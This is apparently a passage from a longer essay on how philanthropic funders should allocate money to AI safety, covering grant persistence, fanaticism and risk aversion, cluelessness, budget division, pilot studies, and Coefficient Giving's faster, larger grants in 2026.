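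MacArthur decided to leave nuclear security funding at the end of 2020 and set aside $30 million for final grants, partly to help important organisations find other donors. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) forecast that its exit would leave a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, even after counting new funders such as Longview. MacArthur had been giving roughly $17 million a year, so if it would otherwise have continued at that rate, her forecast implied that other donors would replace about two thirds of its funding. She also thought filling the gap would not be enough, because the field was already neglected.

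The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* reports that many core organisations had made progress in finding new money, and that a more diverse group of scholars was working on nuclear policy. It also found that the foundation had left at a sensitive moment, when nuclear risks were rising. In *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, grantees told Inside Philanthropy that nuclear security faced the most acute difficulties of the several fields MacArthur was leaving. Because the evaluation came as the last grants ended, it could show that organisations and researchers had survived the exit but not how long they would last without the foundation.

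This history gives AI safety organisations some reason for hope, but MacArthur's grantees had years of warning and money to help them adjust. If a fall in AI share prices wiped out several donors' fortunes at once, their grantees might have neither the warning nor the money. A funder can make its past grants more durable by paying for reserves, or by helping grantees find donors whose money doesn't depend on the same companies.

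### When the danger may come soon

The measured durations, like the hypothetical lapse rates, matter much less if the danger is brief. Suppose again that AI could cause a catastrophe only in the next ten years, and that a law against it takes effect today. If the same law would otherwise have passed in five years, as charities have typically assumed, the grant provides five years of useful protection. If the law's effect fades steadily with the 50-year half-life that Freitas-Groff found, the grant provides about 9.4 years. Assuming at least 100 years of extra protection instead of five makes the law at least 20 times as valuable against a permanent danger, but less than twice as valuable against the ten-year danger. The 9.4-year estimate is probably too high, because narrowly defeated measures were most likely to pass in the first years after their defeat.

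Short timelines also change how a funder should compare projects. If the danger peaks within two years, a benchmark that lasts 14 months covers most of that period, provided it is ready at the start. An engineer who moves to safety work now and leaves after two years could do more good than a student who qualifies in three years and stays for thirty.

Persistence matters more to a funder who expects the danger later. The worried forecasters in the eight-week debate typically expected that in about 20 years AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. In the referendum data, passing a policy raised the chance that it was in force about 20 years later by more than 40 percentage points.

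## Rules for deciding when the estimates disagree

Two funders can agree on every estimate about the mathematicians' institute and still disagree about whether to pay for it. Suppose spending the $10 million on the institute has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction and otherwise achieves nothing. Health charities could use the same money to save 2,000 people, almost certainly, at $5,000 each. The institute would prevent four times as many deaths in expectation, 8,000, but would almost certainly prevent none.

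### Expected value and fanaticism

Of these two uses, a funder who maximises expected value should choose the institute, because 8,000 is more than 2,000. Critics often object that this is a bet on a tiny probability, and the chance that this one grant changes the outcome is indeed tiny. It would be tiny even if catastrophe were likely. The probability of the catastrophe itself isn't tiny, since even the tournament's median superforecaster put it at about 2% by 2100. Similarly, one vote almost never decides a close national election, though the result matters a great deal.

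Some philosophers would ignore any probability below a threshold. With a threshold of one in 10,000, the funder should reject the institute. But a thousand grants like it would cost $10 billion and lower the risk by about one in a thousand, which is well above the threshold. The funder would then reject each grant when considering it alone but approve all thousand as a package.

A donor who counts only people now alive is fairly safe from arguments that rest on tiny chances of enormous benefits, because a grant can save at most 8 billion lives and so needs at least a one in four million chance of success to break even. Counting future generations removes that protection. If humanity lasts another billion years at 10 billion lives a century, 10^17 lives are at stake, and a one in 50 trillion chance is enough to break even.

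Philosophers call the general form of this problem fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines a fanatical view as one which holds that, for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make a gamble at that probability better than the sure benefit. In Wilkinson's example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance of one day making infinitely many happy lives possible. Its expected value is higher than that of preventing the death, even if that chance is one in 10^100.

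Most people find it absurd to prefer a tiny chance of an enormous payoff to a modest certain one, but it is hard to reject that preference without accepting something else that seems absurd. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and has a 99.9% chance of working. He keeps offering swaps, each multiplying the years by ten and reducing the chance by a thousandth. Each swap looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the ticket promises 10^50,000 years and has less than one chance in 10^21 of working. To avoid ending up with that ticket, the person must either refuse a vastly larger prize at some point because of a trivial extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than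 C.

Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, such as how people fared in ancient Egypt. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some arguments for fanaticism count only against the less plausible moderate views, and that others also raise problems for fanatics.

Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes the intermediate position that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme gambles. He expects even cautious donors to agree with expected-value reasoning quite often, because they are already very unsure how much good and bad the world contains. If a donor cares about total welfare, including that of every person and animal that has ever lived, their uncertainty about that total can be so wide that the option with the higher expected value is at least as likely as the alternative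 to exceed any given level of welfare, and more likely to exceed some levels. Anyone who prefers better outcomes should then choose that option, whatever their attitude to risk.

Tarsney calculates that, for a very large possible benefit, this happens roughly when the chance of success exceeds the certain benefit divided by the spread of the donor's uncertainty. If the alternative is saving 2,000 lives for certain, a one-in-a-million chance meets this condition when the spread is more than 2 billion lives, and he thinks it is at least in the billions. The argument works only for donors who add up everyone's welfare and count it equally. It also makes the choice depend on creatures that died long ago, the same feature that Wilkinson finds so odd in views that avoid fanaticism.

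### Aversion to risk and to unknown probabilities

Many donors would choose the health charities because they want to be fairly sure of helping somebody. Others care more about avoiding the worst outcomes for the world. Both groups are risk-averse, but they should reach opposite decisions about the institute.

Suppose a donor would give up saving 10 lives for certain in exchange for a chance to save 1,000 only if that chance were at least 3%, when expected value requires only 1%. One simple formula that fits this donor replaces each probability p with p^1.31. If the donor applies it to what the grant itself achieves, a one-in-a-million chance counts as about one in 70 million. A donor who worries about the state of the world instead applies it to the chance that humanity survives. If that chance is 95%, raising it by a millionth counts for about 1.3 times as much as it would in an ordinary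 expected value calculation.

Another attitude, ambiguity aversion, is a dislike of gambles whose probabilities nobody knows. The one-in-a-million figure might be the average of two equally plausible estimates. In one estimate, the institute lowers the risk by three in a million, and in the other, it raises the risk by one in a million because companies use its theorems to build dangerous systems sooner. A funder with an extreme aversion to ambiguity would consider only the worse estimate.

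| How the funder judges the grant | Number of sure lives it is worth |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 8,000 |
| Averse to making no difference | About 110 |
| Averse to the worst outcomes | About 10,300 |
| Looks only at the worse of the two estimates | −8,000 |

The health charities save 2,000, so the funder should pay for the institute in the first and third cases and refuse in the others. A less extreme ambiguity-averse funder, who only gives the worse estimate extra weight, should still choose the institute if that weight is below about 69%.

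Rethink Priorities applied similar rules to seven kinds of spending on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. By expected value alone, projects to reduce existential risk did 5 to 100 times as much good as the next best option if their benefits lasted 10,000 to 100,000 years. If the benefits lasted only 100 to 1,000 years, they did about as well as campaigns to free hens from cages. They stayed near the top under a rule that gave extra weight only to avoiding the worst outcomes.

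Aversion to making no difference changed the ranking completely. Even a slight aversion made the more speculative existential risk projects worse than doing nothing, because they might achieve nothing or backfire. A donor who would give up saving 10 lives only for at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 should refuse all the existential risk projects. Strong ambiguity aversion also made the speculative projects worse than doing nothing, but projects with a good chance of some effect and little chance of harm did well. The hen campaigns remained a good choice under nearly every rule, and beat malaria nets by more than ten to one.

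Rethink Priorities describes the models as works in progress, and the figures for existential risk depend on guesses about how effective the projects are. The results are better evidence of how much a donor's attitude to risk matters than of which cause is best.

Each attitude has an awkward consequence. The donor who wants to make a difference is partly concerned with their own record, which doesn't matter to the people in danger. If a thousand such donors each refuse to fund something like the institute, together they will leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction that they might all have wanted to remove. A donor averse to the worst outcomes would choose a grant that prevents 1,600 deaths in expectation over one that saves 2,000 people for certain, and so would save fewer people on average. A funder who relies on the worst estimate lets the most pessimistic adviser decide. Doing nothing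 also has unknown consequences, and in the worst estimate of them, the danger is great and nobody else will deal with it.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

The institute might make things worse, and a funder may be unable to tell whether it will. Every action has effects that spread for centuries, and the ones a funder can predict may be a small part of the total. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that it is harmless in some cases and serious in others.

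In her harmless example, helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. That eventually changes which children are conceived, and one of those children might become a dictator. The actual effects don't cancel out, since the sum of many random steps tends to drift away from zero. But refusing to help is just as likely to produce a dictator, so the effects cancel in expectation and the helper can ignore them.

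The serious cases are those where a donor has reasons to expect large unforeseen effects in one direction, other reasons to expect them in the opposite direction, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves gives the example of malaria nets, which change the size of the population by saving children. There are reasonable arguments that this will help later generations and reasonable arguments that it will harm them. A donor can't assume that these arguments cancel out, because there is no reason to think they are equally strong.

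AI safety may be a more troubling example, because people disagree about whether the field has already sped up the technology whose risks it aims to reduce. The field helped create several leading AI companies, and safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI used the method to make ChatGPT, whose success drew enormous investment into AI. Defenders reply that companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, so somebody would soon have found a similar method. If so, the harm was that the boom came some months earlier, and the method may also have made the models easier to control.

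A speed-up of a few months could still matter. Suppose an extra year to prepare for very capable systems would lower the risk by one percentage point. Each month of speed-up would then add about eight basis points of risk. If the whole field has removed 50 basis points, a figure in the middle of Sempere's range, a six-month speed-up would cancel that reduction. Nobody has measured the reduction or the speed-up, and a modest change in either can reverse the verdict on the whole field.

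Greaves suggests representing such doubt with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. For the institute, the set contains one estimate that it lowers the risk by three in a million and another that it raises the risk by one in a million. A permissive rule lets the funder choose any option unless some alternative is better on every estimate in the set. The funder may then pay for either the institute or the health charities, because each is better on one estimate. A strict rule allows an option only if no alternative is better on any estimate, so it forbids both.

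Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that the permissive rule is plausible, and that it undermines many of the rankings effective altruists have proposed because indirect effects are so uncertain. His argument applies even to the choice between preventing deaths from malaria and granting the wishes of sick children. The best objection to the rule is that it gives funders very little guidance, because it permits them to do almost anything.

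With the two estimates above, the institute has a higher expected value than the health charities only if the funder gives the optimistic estimate a probability of more than 31%. A funder who gives it 35% should therefore fund the institute and one who gives it 30% should not, but neither has evidence that the other is wrong. This is a problem for a sceptic who says the funder should just choose a probability and maximise expected value.

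The better practical response to cluelessness is to look for projects where the reasons for expecting harm are weak. A theorem about how AI systems learn might help a company build a stronger system, but it is harder to see how better server security would. Cluelessness is a poor reason to fund the health charities instead, because their long-run effects are uncertain too.

### Dividing the money

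Open Philanthropy adopted another response to deep disagreement, called worldview diversification. It divides its budget among several sets of moral and factual beliefs that it finds plausible, such as one that gives great weight to future generations, one that focuses on people alive now and one that gives great weight to animals. It then spends each share on whatever does the most good according to that set of beliefs.

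Beckstead and Thomas show that if people use expected utility to weigh moral theories against one another, anyone who gives a fanatical theory any credence at all has to act fanatically. Giving each theory a fixed share of the budget protects a funder from this, because even the theory with the highest stakes determines only how its own share is spent.

The funder would then have to compare the institute with other AI safety projects instead of malaria charities. A one-in-a-million chance for $10 million works out at $1 billion per basis point, while Sempere's median estimate for the AI safety community is $27 million. On those figures, the funder should reject the institute and fund other safety research.

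The main objection is that fixed shares can waste money. The institute costs $1,250 per expected life saved. If the AI budget is too small to include it while the health budget is spent at $5,000 a life, moving money from health to AI would save more people, even counting only those alive today. Equalising marginal returns across funds, as Coefficient Giving has tried to do, reduces this waste. But it requires a common measure of value, and the difficulty of agreeing on one was a reason for dividing the money.

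A funder can also divide its budget among evaluators who disagree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several evaluators to judge the same applications. Each estimates how much good the next dollar would do for every applicant, and how quickly that falls as the applicant gets more. Software then works out how each evaluator would spend a share of the budget. The donors decide how large those shares are and can adjust the final grants. An applicant that one evaluator rates highly can get money from that evaluator's share even if the others expect nothing from it.

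Letting any one evaluator approve funding is useful when good ideas look strange to most people, but it also makes harmful projects more likely to be funded. If each of five evaluators has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is a 41% chance that at least one will support it. This resembles the optimiser's curse, because the decision depends on whoever overrates the project most. A veto for serious harm would help, though the evaluators would then have to agree on what counts as serious. Having five evaluators also adds little if they have all read the same reports and trust the same friends.

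### Paying to find out

A funder can follow any of these rules and still decide in stages. Suppose a $20 million programme has a 25% chance of being worth $60 million and a 75% chance of being worth $8 million. Its expected value is $21 million, so funding it outright gains $1 million on average. If a $1 million pilot would show for certain which value is right, the funder could run the pilot first and pay the $20 million only if the programme is worth $60 million. That gives a 25% chance of gaining $40 million, or $9 million on average after subtracting the cost of the pilot.

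The pilot is worth so much because it prevents a $12 million loss that would otherwise occur three times out of four. A funder who already thinks the programme has a 75% chance of being good expects to gain $27 million by funding it outright and $29 million by running the pilot first, so the pilot adds only $2 million.

If the danger may arrive soon, waiting for the pilot can also make a good programme less valuable. Suppose the delay reduces its value by 15%. The doubtful funder still gains more by waiting ($6.75 million) than by funding at once ($1 million), but the confident funder now gains more by funding at once ($27 million) than by waiting (about $22 million). The doubtful funder should run the pilot unless the delay would reduce a good programme's value by more than 53%, while the confident funder should skip it if the reduction would be more than about 4%.

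Real pilots are also less informative. If the pilot gives the right answer 80% of the time, the doubtful funder gains $5.2 million on average instead of $9 million. Below about 58% accuracy, the funder should skip the pilot even if the delay costs nothing.

A pilot is less useful when useful and useless institutes are almost equally likely to reach its milestone. If the milestone were recruiting ten mathematicians, which 80% of useful institutes and 70% of useless ones would manage, the doubtful funder would gain only $0.7 million from the pilot, less than from funding the programme outright.

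### Coefficient Giving's larger and faster grants

This bears on Coefficient Giving's decision to spend faster in 2026. It has made most of its grants of over $20 million for global catastrophic risks this year. The largest for AI safety is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The funder has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator.

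Coefficient Giving offers two main reasons for urgency. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking now thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, citing faster technical progress, the rise of AI agents that write code, AI companies' growing revenue and personal experience with the systems. The funder also expects much more philanthropic money to arrive and wants organisations to be ready to use it. Because those organisations need time to hire and plan, the funder considers money today worth more than the same amount in two years.

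The grantmaker's shortage of staff is another reason, perhaps the strongest. Suppose it could spend a year either investigating four proposals like the $20 million programme thoroughly enough to judge each one correctly, or reviewing twelve quickly and judging each with 80% accuracy.

| | Four thorough investigations | Twelve quick ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of grants | 1 | 4.2 |
| Money spent | $20 million | $84 million |
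| Gain after costs | $40 million | $74 million |
| Value per dollar spent | $3.00 | $1.89 |

A funder with plenty of money and few grantmakers should work quickly, even though it will make more mistakes and each dollar will do less good. Quick decisions therefore make sense for Coefficient Giving, but a donor with little money should investigate thoroughly instead of copying that approach.

The 12-day approval of the mathematicians' institute is also easier to defend than it looks, because a few more months of interviews would probably have taught the funder little about whether mathematicians can prove anything useful. Coefficient Giving calls the $10 million an initial grant, so it can serve as a pilot for a larger one, and the work can start while the funder learns.

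Making grants larger while making investigations shorter is harder to defend. A thorough investigation costs about the same for a $160 million grant as for a $10 million one, but it can prevent a much larger waste. Coefficient Giving says it cut steps especially for grants clearly above its bar, where more information would rarely change the decision. That is sound if its staff can recognise such grants, but their past predictions were least reliable when they felt almost certain.

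Spending quickly can also do harm that more money can't undo, as critics say of the 2017 grant to OpenAI. And some of the extra spending may buy less than it appears to. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to raise salaries to compete for talented people. This adds a researcher to the field when a grantee hires someone from an AI company's product team, but hiring from another safety group only makes the field's existing work more expensive.

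The case for waiting depends mostly on what a funder expects to learn. Suppose $1 invested at 10% a year grows to $1.21 in two years, and there is a 15% chance each year that the danger arrives before the funder can spend it. The chance of spending the money in time is 72%, so its expected value is about 87 cents. The funder should wait only if it expects to spend the money at least 14% more effectively after two years. Better evidence about which safety methods work could easily make that much difference. But if new donors' money also halves the good done by an extra dollar, the funder's grants would have to become more than twice as effective to justify waiting.

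The expected new money is therefore a reason to spend early only if it arrives, and Coefficient Giving admits that nobody knows how much will come or when. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity on a three-year grant. If new donors don't appear before that grant ends, Coefficient Giving will have to either fund the larger organisation itself or let it shrink.
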